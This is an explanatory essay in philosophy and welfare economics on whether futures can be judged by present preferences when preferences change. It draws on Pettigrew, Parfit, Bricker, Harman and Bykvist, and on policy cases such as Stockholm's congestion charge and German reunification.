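# Whether future outcomes can be judged by present preferences when preferences change

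## What does it mean to judge a future by preferences?

Moral philosophers, economists and decision theorists often judge an outcome by how well it matches what someone wants. This works well when those preferences stay the same, but they often change as the outcome unfolds. When a couple has a child, or a country moves its population from farms to cities, the people living in the resulting future want different things from the people who made the choice. The later people may be glad of a change that the earlier ones would have refused, so it is unclear whose preferences should decide whether the future is good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), finds this problem in personal decisions, government intervention and whole societies' efforts to shape the far future.

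### Preferences and their satisfaction

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by what a person wants or values. It can be a taste, such as liking tea better than coffee, or a considered moral judgement, such as wanting to live in a fair country more than a rich one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as evaluations that belong to a person or group and always compare one thing with another. The comparison matters because nearly everybody wants both clean air and cheap fuel, and a choice between them depends on which they want more.

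Theorists represent such rankings with numbers called utilities, where u(A) > u(B) exactly when a person prefers A to B. If the numbers show only order, 6 and 4 represent the same preference as 600 and 1. Theorists use gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist. His best outcome, set at 1, would be success as an artist, and his worst, set at 0, would be to struggle on as an artist with the preferences of a banker. If Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, his present life scores 0.8.

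An outcome satisfies a preference when things turn out the way the person wants, whether or not the person feels pleased. A mother who wants her son to be safe abroad gets what she wants if he is safe, even in a week when no news reaches her. On the preference satisfaction view of welfare, people are better off the more of what they want comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view with two rivals, one based on material conditions such as food and shelter and the other on states of mind such as happiness. Preference satisfaction is attractive because nobody else has to decide what is good for the person. Its best-known weakness is that people sometimes want things out of ignorance or malice. Its defenders usually reply by counting only the preferences people would still have under some condition, such as full information and clear thinking.

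People also have preferences about things beyond their own lives. Voorhoeve discusses only what people want for themselves, but judging a whole future involves more than that. A person can rank two futures by how well her own life would go or by how just the world would be, and the two rankings may well differ. A change in her preferences can alter either ranking.

### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

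Standard decision theory takes a person's preferences as given and works out which action serves them best. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. She scores a successful application at 20, a failed one at −10 because of the wasted effort, and not applying at 0. She puts her chance of acceptance at 40 per cent. Applying is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 on average, which is more than 0, so she should apply. If she learns that her chance is only 30 per cent, the average falls to −1 and she should not apply. Her assessment of applying has changed, but her scores for the three outcomes have not. The calculation does not allow for the possibility that three years of study will change those scores. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in a paper also called *Preference Change*, observe that most models of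 rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do.

Economists have long known that this is a simplification. Alfred Marshall, who stated the law that each further helping of a good brings less extra satisfaction, added that it allows no time for the consumer's tastes to change. He noted that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, quote this remark and dispute it. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their account, the music lover has wanted musical appreciation to the same degree all along. Listening builds his skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. Because appreciation then takes less time to produce, he consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use lowers the user's later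 capacity for euphoria, and he may need more of the drug even as he gets less euphoria from it.

If every apparent change of taste were like this, we could judge all futures by one unchanging set of scores, and the problem would largely disappear. But Stigler and Becker propose stable tastes only as a useful hypothesis for explaining behaviour, and they grant that it cannot be proved directly. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a model with fixed tastes may fit the data and still be false. Heroin, growing up and pregnancy all act on the nervous system, where preferences have their physical basis. Strohmaier and Messerli also quote the philosopher Richard Bradley, who warns that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. This seems right, at least for the larger changes in a life. Someone who gives up an absorbing career to raise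 a child may have wanted "a good life" both before and after, but that want is too broad to rank the career against the child.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest changes in preference come from new information. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left-hand one has won, and then strongly prefers it. She wanted a winning ticket from the start, and the news only told her which one it was. Her earlier and later preferences don't conflict, because she would have chosen the same ticket earlier had she known.

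Tastes can also change without new information. Voorhoeve describes a woman who plans to celebrate her birthday at her favourite fish restaurant but, when the day comes, would rather eat steak. If all she cares about at both times is how much pleasure the meal gives her, her earlier and later selves can agree that she should have the steak. Her ranking of dishes has changed, but she would still use the same ranking to judge changes in her own tastes.

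Genuine value change goes further, because it alters what a person ultimately cares about. In Open for Debate, Pettigrew gives the example of people who are fairly indifferent to the prospect of having a child but, once the child arrives, value raising it above almost everything else. They may have no constant aim, like the pleasure of the meal, that they could appeal to both before and after the change. Voorhoeve's artist, Paul, is in the same position. He enjoys painting more than finance, but he also thinks a life devoted to art is superior, and he would not want to lose his artistic values even in exchange for wealth and a banker's contentment with it.

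Value change and new information are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who no longer likes company after receiving a letter about the death of someone close. The information in the letter changed what the person wanted, whereas the winning number showed a better way to get something already wanted. A single preference can also have two reasons behind it. A citizen may prefer democracy both for its own sake and because she believes it curbs corruption. If she lost that belief, she would still prefer democracy for its own sake.

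The fourth kind of change is one that somebody else brings about on purpose. A father takes his daughter to football every Saturday, hoping she will come to love the game. Such cases are distinguished by their cause, since the person doing the influencing may work through information, habit or a conversion of values. The cause can matter to the verdict. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, oppression or the subversion of a person's thinking might discredit her later opinion of how well she is doing, and he sets those cases aside to study changes without this problem. The football father hardly belongs with them, though people dispute where the line falls. Deliberate influence is also worrying because, as *A Case for Preference-Directed Utilitarianism* points out, preferences and facts can be brought into line by changing the preferences instead of the facts. Anyone who is trying to raise satisfaction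 and has some power over what others want can do this.

### Two futures and three sets of scores

Suppose the people of a valley can keep it as farmland (future A) or let a city grow there (future B). Either choice would shape the values of the people who live there. Scores from 0 to 10 show how much the people concerned like each future, and any score above 0 means they like it to some degree.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Future A (farmland) | Future B (city) |
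|---|---|---|
| People now | 6 | 4 |
| People in future A | 8 | 2 |
| People in future B | 3 | 9 |

A is better by the preferences people have now, scoring 6 against 4 for B. If we instead score each future by the preferences of the people who would live in it, B is better, with 9 against 8 for A. Nobody in the example has made a mistake or lacks a fact. Waiting to ask people later how things turned out will not help, because the valley's inhabitants will prefer whichever outcome they live with, the farmland or the city.

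Philosophers have described the same pattern within single lives. In Bykvist (2007), *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, someone must choose between teaching philosophy at Oxford and playing folk fiddle for a living in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. In Voorhoeve's numerical version of Paul's case, Paul uses his artist's preferences to rate his present life 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences 0.3, but if he became that banker he would rate the banker's life 1. In Bykvist's other example, the pattern is reversed, and a person will prefer whichever life they don't have. If married, they will hold marriage to an exacting ideal and prefer to be single, and if single, they will relax the ideal and prefer to be married.

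These cases all lack an agreed standpoint, meaning the set of preferences used to score an outcome. One candidate is the present standpoint, which gives the top row of the table and favours A. Another is the future standpoint, which can mean two things. It can mean judging each future by the preferences of its own inhabitants, which favours B. It can also mean deferring to whichever people actually come to exist, so that A is better if the valley chooses A and B is better if it chooses B. Bykvist objects that rules of this second sort are no use to anyone deliberating, who would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what was best.

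A third possibility is to combine present and future scores, in which case the verdict depends on the weight given to each. A fourth, which has no row in the table, is to use idealised preferences, those that people would have with full information and careful reflection. The last is a standard independent of preferences, such as a list of goods that make a life go well whatever the person wants. Voorhoeve's suggested entries include health, leisure, and time with family and friends. Such a list would not entirely remove the problem. Bykvist notes that some theories count a life as good when it is both worthwhile and welcome to the person living it, and use her preferences to choose between two equally worthwhile lives. Those theories still need a rule for which of her preferences to use.

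Each row of the table treats a whole population as if it had one ranking, which no real population has. A more serious problem is that comparing 9 with 8 assumes that scores from different standpoints lie on a common scale. Utilities built from gambles do not provide such a scale, because the theorist can choose the zero and the unit separately for each set of preferences. If we halve both numbers in the bottom row, the people of the city score the farmland at 1.5 and the city at 4.5. They still rank the two futures as before and would accept the same gambles, but the comparison between inhabitants is now 8 against 4.5, which favours A. Setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, as Voorhoeve does for Paul, would produce a tie if A and B were the only outcomes. None of this rescaling changes the verdict of the top row, because that row compares two scores from the same standpoint.

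Bykvist thinks that refusing to compare scores across standpoints gives up too much. People readily say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and he sees no reason why the possible selves of one person should be harder to compare. He also describes someone who would detest both of two lives if she were leading the first, and would love both equally if she were leading the second. From either standpoint alone the two lives tie, which seems absurd, since she would hate living the first and love living the second. Recognizing the problem there requires only the difference between loving and hating. The valley case is less stark because its people would like whichever future they lived in, and B's one-point lead is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of liking in the city as on the farms.

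## Should a person choose by the values they have now or the ones they will have?

In the preface to his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for friends and for the activities he values outside work, but he has seen friends' values change when they became parents and thinks his own could too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes such a choice as a conflict between two rankings. A would-be parent should not adopt according to the preferences he has while child-free, but should according to those he would have as a parent. The people of a valley who must choose between farmland and a city face a similar conflict, except that they also choose for others. Someone deciding about her own life will live with the result herself, so nobody can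 accuse her of imposing her values on strangers, but she still has to decide which of her values to go by.

### Acting on present aims

The simplest answer is that a person should choose by what she wants now. Philosophers call this present-aim theory, which holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what she wants or values at the time. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends a strict version, on which someone has a reason for an action if and only if it fulfils one of her current desires or is a means to fulfilling one. This need not make anyone selfish or short-sighted. A woman who now cares about her old age has a reason to save for it, and one who cares more about her cause than her comfort has a reason to sacrifice her comfort. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, likewise claims that it is often rational to act against one's own best interests.

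Parfit's best-known case of changing values concerns a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) quotes the two precautions he takes. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. Suppose he grows conservative in middle age and asks her to consent. On present-aim theory, the young man had good reason to bind his later self, and the older man has equally good reason to try to get free. This leaves his wife without an answer about which of them to side with.

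Parfit thought his account of personal identity could help the wife. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already compared being the same person over time with being a person, which can be understood as having certain other properties to some degree. If sameness over time also comes in degrees, the wife can regard the conservative as partly somebody else, who cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man he used to be. *Parfit and the Russians* replies that this view might be much harder to live by than Parfit allows. If the older man is too different to release his wife from her promise, it is unclear why he should still owe the young man's debts or be bound by his marriage vows.

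People side more readily with the earlier self when the change is brief. Pettigrew describes someone who at one o'clock wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once logged on he will want thirty, and that by half past one he will again wish he had stopped at five. His preferences before and after agree, and only the one in between differs. The Russian's case is different because he may remain a conservative until he dies. Requiring people to stick to their earlier plans would not help either. Pettigrew objects that anyone who once made a plan for a whole life could then never rationally form a new preference and act on it.

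### Desires that lapse and ideals that do not

The persimmon in the title of the 2002 defence comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In his example, someone has a passing desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, when she will no longer want one. If current desires give reasons regardless of later ones, she has a reason to arrange for the persimmon. Nagel thinks acting on this desire would be plainly irrational. But a present-aim theorist cannot simply disregard current desires about the future, because the woman saving for her old age is acting on one. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports a related complaint from Parfit, that such theories cannot explain why future reasons seem to have authority now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right, because future reasons have this authority in some cases but not all.

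*Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) takes from Parfit a distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. This distinction removes part of the puzzle. A diner ordering a large meal wants dessert afterwards, but only if she still wants it then. She will be full by then, and she already prefers to have no dessert if she will not want any, so her present and future selves do not disagree. Most tastes are conditional in this way, and the desire for the persimmon probably is too.

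Bricker contrasts the diner with a man whose one passion has always been to write a masterpiece and win fame after his death. He finishes the book just as a fatal illness strikes. He then stops caring about posthumous fame, though not on a whim, and would rather not send the manuscript to a publisher. If someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave that decision to an altered later self, he would probably have answered "definitely not!" His earlier desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Bykvist thinks this is characteristic of ideals. Bykvist wants now to be honest in the future, even if he has become dishonest by then and no longer cares. The young Russian's socialism is an ideal in this sense, which is why he goes to a lawyer.

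The distinction affects how we should read the scores for the valley. Suppose they belong to one farmer deciding whether to stay on the land (A) or move to the city (B). She now scores A at 6 and B at 4. If she stays, she will score her life at 8, and if she moves, she will score city life at 9. If her love of farming is a taste, she may already care only about how much she will like her life, and then she has little reason to resist the move. But if she thinks working the land is a better way to live, her current scores reflect that judgement, and expecting to like the city does not change it.

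Another proposal for settling such conflicts uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. *Choosing for Changing Selves* describes a man called Giang who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. Spending time with his light-hearted friend Gail would change him in a way he already endorses, which seems a good reason to see more of her. Meta-preferences help less with the adoption, because Pettigrew thinks they often change along with the preferences they are about. While he is child-free, the man prefers to be someone who puts friends first, but as a father he would prefer to be someone who puts his child first.

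### Counting every time equally

Nagel's own view, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), is that a person should see herself as equally real at every stage of her life, so the mere date of a reason cannot deprive it of force. Bricker turned temporal neutrality of this kind into a calculation. He wanted to judge how prudent a whole life had been, and he did not claim that prudence is the only rational way to live, or even that it is rational. A man may achieve every goal of his youth and look back on them in old age with disgust. Bricker thinks that neither the young man's satisfaction nor the old man's disgust can be the whole verdict on his prudence, so he averages over the life:

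U(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + u_T(x)] ÷ T

One account of prudence adds up how much a person values a possible course of life in each year they live, so how long they hold a preference matters as well as how strong it is. Suppose a Russian landowner spends ten years as a socialist, preferring to give the land away by 10 points a year, and forty years as a conservative, preferring to keep it by 3 points a year. The socialist years contribute 100 points and the conservative years 120, so keeping the land is narrowly the more prudent choice.

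Bricker divides by T, the length of the life, because adding alone can rank a longer life above a shorter one that the person always prefers. He imagines a man who has lived fifty years and can either die now or live one more year in severe decline. At every time in either life, the man values the shorter life at 101 and the longer at 100. The totals are 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter life and 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer. The averages are 101 and 100, which match his preference.

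When a choice will change what a person wants, Bricker scores each possible life by the preferences the person would have in it. In his example, a philosopher can take his only job offer, in rural Wyoming, or become a taxi driver in New York. As a taxi driver he would hate the idea of Wyoming, but if he moved there he would come to prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied with his life than if he had stayed. Bricker concludes that moving is more prudent, and that it does not matter how the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone.

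Bricker's rule, which gives equal weight to a person's preferences at every time, is less attractive when a drug changes those preferences. He considers a complacency pill that makes people completely satisfied with whatever happens to them. The rule seems to recommend the pill even to someone who now finds the idea abhorrent. Bricker answers that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences is like death, so the contented person who wakes up afterwards may not be the one who took the pill. He also suspects that identity can come in degrees. If so, becoming a parent or moving to Wyoming may also involve some loss of the earlier self, which the rule doesn't take into account.

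### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. Whichever self has to decide should use a weighted average of what they all value:

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and uᵢ(o) is the value that self i gives to outcome o. The selves include the person's past selves, her present self and the future selves who would exist if o came about. When outcomes are uncertain, she multiplies each outcome's weighted total by the probability she now assigns to that outcome.

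We can apply this to the farmer by ignoring her past selves and giving her present self weight w and her future self weight 1 − w. Staying on the farm scores 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w, and moving to the city scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. Staying scores higher only if 8 − 2w > 9 − 5w, which means w > 1/3.

| Weight on the present self (w) | Farm (8 − 2w) | City (9 − 5w) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
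| 0 | 8 | 9 | City |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 8 | City |
| 1/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | Farm |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Farm |

The bottom row of this table represents the present standpoint, and in the top row the selves who would live with each outcome make the whole decision. So the rule measures how far a person would have to lean towards one of these standpoints before her decision changed, rather than choosing between them.

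As in the valley, these totals make sense only if a point means the same amount to each self. *Choosing for Changing Selves* considers several ways to arrange this. One is the zero-one rule, which sets each self's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Under this rule, the valley's two futures tied when their own inhabitants scored them. Here it would give the farm 1 and the city 1 − w, so the farm would win if the present self had any weight at all. Another method looks for fixed points, outcomes that matter as much to a person after the change as before. If the farmer would feel the same about a broken leg and about a week with her sister wherever she lived, those two outcomes could set the zero and the unit for both selves. This seems more promising than the zero-one rule, which cannot allow for someone coming to care more about everything, but it requires two outcomes whose importance to the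 person does not change.

The weights are harder to justify. According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew puts few absolute limits on them but thinks some more reasonable than others. He would give more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one through shared memories and similar values. Otherwise a person might abandon her values whenever a different set would be slightly better satisfied. In his example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values well, or a police officer, which would make her more conformist and then suit her new values very slightly better. Pettigrew would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices a person is justly benefiting from, such as the student who gave up her evenings for the qualification with which her older self earns a living.

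Burri doubts that Pettigrew's rule gives people much guidance. She discusses his character Fernando, whose situation resembles the young Russian's. Fernando's pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He would like to do so now, but in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money to charity because he is closer to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this too, since the weights can reflect moral quality, but Burri objects that a rule compatible with either answer leaves most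 of the decision to the chooser. She still recommends Pettigrew's book because she believes no other work in decision theory could do much better.

Randell (2023), in a note in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, mentions a different objection from Yoaav Isaacs. He thinks present and future utilities need no compromise, because a person can give her future utilities due consideration within her present ones. This would bring us back to present-aim theory. It also raises a problem for the farmer's calculation, because if her scores of 6 and 4 already reflect her concern for her later happiness, averaging them with her later scores counts that happiness twice. To use Pettigrew's rule, she would first have to set that concern aside, and people may find it hard to say what they would want if they did not care how things would turn out for them.

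### "I'll be glad I did it"

Pettigrew's rule lets a person's later approval of a choice count in favour of making it. People often reason this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, recalls an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She could see that she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, since if she has the baby she will love the child and be glad she had it, but few people would agree that she should therefore go ahead.

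Harman denies that love will have warped the young mother's judgement. She sets aside cases in which the later approval is unreasonable, such as when a drug makes people happy with choices that ruin them, and cases in which it comes from misleading evidence. The mother may see clearly that waiting would have meant a better education, a more fulfilling career and an easier start with a different child, and still not wish that her own child had never existed. Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable.

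The inference from the later preference to the earlier one fails. It relies on a principle that Harman states roughly as follows: if I reasonably expect that I will reasonably prefer something later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, I should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the standard for a belief is always truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. A better-informed later self is therefore a kind of expert. Preferences have no such fixed standard, because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. At fourteen the girl has no child to love, so she does not yet have the reason that will later make her preference reasonable.

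Harman thinks it is not enough to object that the argument supports both choices. The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a son in her twenties, but people who expect to be glad either way often conclude that either choice would be reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen would not be. Expected gladness is a good guide only when it is a sign that a choice is better in ways the person already has reason to care about, as it was on the evening of the paper.

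Harman's more controversial example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. If they decide against it, they will love the deaf man he becomes and be glad of their choice. Harman believes that deafness limits a life in ways that deaf culture does not make up for, which many deaf advocates reject. But her objection to choosing on the basis of that later gladness does not depend on this belief. She argues that the couple's love for the man he becomes cannot guide them while he is still a baby whose character has yet to form.

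This is a problem for any rule that always gives future selves some weight. The girl's present preferences may outweigh her later gladness in Pettigrew's average, and then the rule gives the right answer. But if Harman is correct, her later gladness gives her no reason at fourteen, so the average should not include it. Harman leaves open the principle that people should do what they will reasonably be glad they did if they would also reasonably regret not doing it. The farmer cannot use that principle, because she would be glad of whichever life she chose.

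### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The calculations so far assume that people can put numbers on lives they have never led. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that they sometimes cannot. As Randell explains, some experiences teach a person what something is like when she had no way of knowing beforehand. Tasting durian for the first time is the usual example. Other experiences change a central part of who someone is, such as her values. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, as having a child may. A person deciding whether to have such an experience does not know what it will be like, so she cannot use that to judge how good it will be. She also does not know which set of values to judge it by.

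Pettigrew's weights address only the second difficulty. For the first, he suggests treating one's own future values as uncertain and estimating them from statistics and other people's reports. Suppose our farmer learns that people like her who move to the city have a 70 per cent chance of later scoring it at 9 and a 30 per cent chance of scoring it at 2. Her expected later score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. The city's total becomes 6.9 − 2.9w, which is below the farm's 8 − 2w whatever weight she uses. Burri reports that Paul and the philosopher Sarah Moss both object that people can never adequately predict how such an experience would change their outlook. The objection is weaker for parenthood, which billions of people have been through, than for a change that few or none have made. But even parents' reports come from people whose values the experience has already changed.

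Randell herself objects to Pettigrew's use of gambles to measure utilities. She argues that comparing a gamble with a certain outcome leaves out the value that risk can have in itself. Mountaineers don't want their friends to die or their own limbs to break, but climbing Everest with a guarantee of safety would be a different and lesser experience. She thinks the same is true of many life changes. A new teacher risks becoming like colleagues who have given up on their pupils, and someone who stays committed despite that risk can take a pride in it that would otherwise be impossible. A comparison that treats "being a teacher" as a certain outcome measures the value of teaching without that risk.

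One reply is to include the risk in the outcome, as in "becoming a teacher and staying committed in spite of the pressure". Randell answers that this still settles in advance whether the teacher succeeds, so no real risk remains. She limits her objection, since marrying a partner of many years may involve little risk of this sort, and some risks, such as danger to one's child, only make things worse. Pettigrew concedes that willingness to gamble does not always match strength of desire, though he thinks it usually does. Randell's objection counts against measuring utilities with gambles over certain outcomes, but it does not show that averaging the selves' utilities is wrong if someone can find a better way to measure what those selves value.

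### Whether shifting preferences can measure well-being

Everyone in these disputes uses preferences to score lives and argues about whose preferences to use. Bykvist asks whether preferences that vary with the life a person leads can be a standard of well-being at all. He shows that two principles that look equally natural contradict each other. We can apply his numbers to a choice between a quiet life and an adventurous one. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and 0 means she is neutral.

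| If she leads | She scores the quiet life | She scores the adventurous life |
|---|---|---|
| the quiet life | 0 | −2 |
| the adventurous life | 8 | 6 |

On the first principle, a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while leading it. She would rate the adventurous life at 6 while leading it, but the quiet life at only 0 while leading that one, so only the adventurous life is good for her and the quiet life cannot be better. On the second principle, one life is better for a person than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. She would prefer the quiet life by 0 to −2 if she led it and by 8 to 6 if she led the adventurous one, so the quiet life must be better, and the two principles cannot both be true.

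Full information does not remove the difficulty. A person who wants to marry only if she would enjoy it may stop wanting to when she learns that she would not. But someone who regards marriage as sacred wants it whether or not she would enjoy it, and two possible selves with different ideals may still disagree however much they know. Bykvist therefore gives up the second principle. He compares only what a person would feel about each life while leading it, here 0 against 6, and judges the adventurous life better for her. Bricker's verdict on Wyoming follows the same pattern, as does the top row of the farmer's table, where the present self has no weight and the city is the better choice.

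This gives well-being a stable standard, but someone who has taken a complacency pill would score her life very highly while leading it. Bykvist assumes that we have already excluded desires that are not rational, autonomous and authentic, and he has to rely on that assumption to rule out the pill. He also supposes that each possible self keeps the same attitudes throughout her life, so he sets aside conflicts between earlier and later years, such as the Russian's. Even a complete account of what is better for the Russian would not tell him whether to sign the document, because he wants the peasants to have the land for their sake and not for his own.

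## How should a policy be judged when it changes what people want?

Stockholm began charging drivers to cross the boundary of its inner city in January 2006, when about two-thirds of residents opposed the charge. By 2011, around 70 per cent supported it, and no political party wanted to abolish it. A government following residents' preferences would have dropped the plan before it began but kept the charge five years later. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) examines how opinion changed so much. Unlike the farmer choosing between the land and the city, a government decides for people who disagree, and its policy may help produce the approval it later uses to justify that policy.

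### What changes when opinion changes

The Green party had demanded the Stockholm trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised voters no road tolls. The charge cut traffic across the boundary by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep it.

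The rise in support does not seem to have come from people discovering that the charge worked. Eliasson tested this explanation with six surveys, which drew 1,600 responses in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006, and between 1,837 and 3,040 in each of the three later rounds. In any one year, people who stood to gain from the charge or believed in its effects were much more likely to support it. But beliefs about its effects changed little over the period, while support rose considerably in every group. People also seem not to have noticed more than half of the shift in their own attitudes, so asking them afterwards whether the policy had changed their views would have been misleading.

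Hess and Börjesson (2019) asked people in two Swedish cities, one Finnish city and one French city very similar questions, and found that much the same general attitudes helped to explain how people in all four would vote on a congestion charge. They conclude that support rises after a charge begins mainly because people tend to accept whatever is already in place. Eliasson places more weight on framing. In this account, people who have no settled view on a new question borrow one from a familiar question, so the term "road toll" makes them think of taxes, while "environmental charge" makes them think of nature. Under either explanation, residents came to prefer the charge to free roads without much change in what they ultimately cared about. Familiarity does not always increase support, however. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a ten-year retrospective, found support increasing in Stockholm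 but declining in Gothenburg, where a similar charge began in 2013.

Germany's division offers evidence of a deeper change. It put millions of people under communism for reasons unrelated to their tastes, so researchers can treat it as close to an experiment. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. They estimated that the two populations would take one to two generations to converge. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar (2023) still found a gap 27 years after reunification, and convergence had slowed. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that their parents had passed their preferences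 on to them.

This looks more like genuine value change than the Stockholm result does, but views about the state also depend partly on beliefs about what works. An East German might favour public provision because she cares more about equality, or because she has seen it work and doubts that private insurance will. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, quotes two explanations the researchers considered. Schools may have taught people the virtues of communism, or people may have become used to a large public sector.

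Sometimes a policy changes only what people think others want, not their own values or their beliefs about the policy. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, combined an experiment with repeated surveys around the 2015 US ruling. After the ruling, people thought Americans in general were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own attitudes did not change. Such people may speak and act differently, but they have no new preference to count in the policy's favour.

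Talking with people directly can change their attitudes. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, studied door-to-door conversations with 501 voters in South Florida. Some voters talked for about ten minutes about times when other people had judged them for being different, and the rest talked about recycling. The first group showed less prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Because the canvassers drew on the voters' own experience of unfair treatment, the conversations may have extended a value the voters already held instead of giving them a new one.

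### Approval before and approval after

Economists usually judge a project by adding up its gains and losses as the people affected value them. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2012) compares using this method when preferences depend on the economy to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists have clung to the assumption of fixed preferences because they wanted to judge an economy by what individuals want, without imposing a collective view of which goods are worth having, and saw no other way to do so.

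Planners have to decide which point in time to take people's preferences from when they judge a policy. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, points out that Americans judged energy policy by different criteria in 1973 than in 1953 because they had come to care more about the environment. He describes two procedures. Under "assumed permanence", planners treat current opinion as final, choose the best policy by that standard, and do the same at each review. They need no forecast of opinion, but they may commit early to a policy that later looks disastrous and is expensive to undo. Under the "hindsight criterion", they choose the policy they expect people to rate highest at the end of the planning period. Witsenhausen thinks this makes sense only if people grow wiser with time, which he calls an optimistic assumption. As a compromise, he suggests that planners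 look a limited distance ahead, perhaps to the next election.

In 2005, a planner using assumed permanence would have rejected Stockholm's road charge, while one using the hindsight criterion with an end date of 2011 would have introduced it. Witsenhausen treats future opinion as something planners forecast, but a government that can also influence opinion could do well by the hindsight criterion just by making people easier to please.

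A stricter rule would require approval both before and after preferences change. Von Weizsäcker proposes such a test for public projects. People must consider a project worth doing with the preferences they have beforehand, and worth having done with the preferences they have afterwards. The Stockholm charge fails the first half of this test, and so would the abolition of slavery wherever most voters favoured slavery. Even if a government accepts these losses to be safe, a series of projects that pass both halves can still bring no overall progress.

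### A circle of approved steps

Suppose the people of the valley can now choose among farmland, a market town and a city. Their tastes adjust to wherever they live. The scores below show how people accustomed to each place would rate all three.

| People used to | Farmland | Market town | City | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 5 | 6 | 4 | Market town |
| Market town | 4 | 5 | 6 | City |
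| City | 6 | 4 | 5 | Farmland |

The farmers want shops and company, so they vote to build a market town. Once they are townspeople, they want theatres and better jobs, so they vote to expand the town into a city. After some years of crowds and noise, they vote to restore the fields. The valley is back where it started, and its people will soon want a market town again.

Everyone approved every step beforehand. They also approved afterwards, because the townspeople rate the town 5 and farmland 4, the city people rate the city 5 and the town 4, and the farmers rate farmland 5 and the city 4. If each round of building and demolition took away half a point, every move would still have seemed worthwhile, since the expected gain from each was one point. But after three rounds, the valley would be farmland again, with half a point lost to the work each time.

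A person can also welcome every change in a series and end up where they started. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) imagines that he owns a piano and willingly sells it for €500. He then misses it, comes to value it at €700, and buys it back at that price. If somebody then gives him €200, he has the same piano and the same money as before, although he welcomed all three changes. Without the gift he would be €200 poorer, and others could profit by trading with him repeatedly. He thinks we could hardly call such a process progress.

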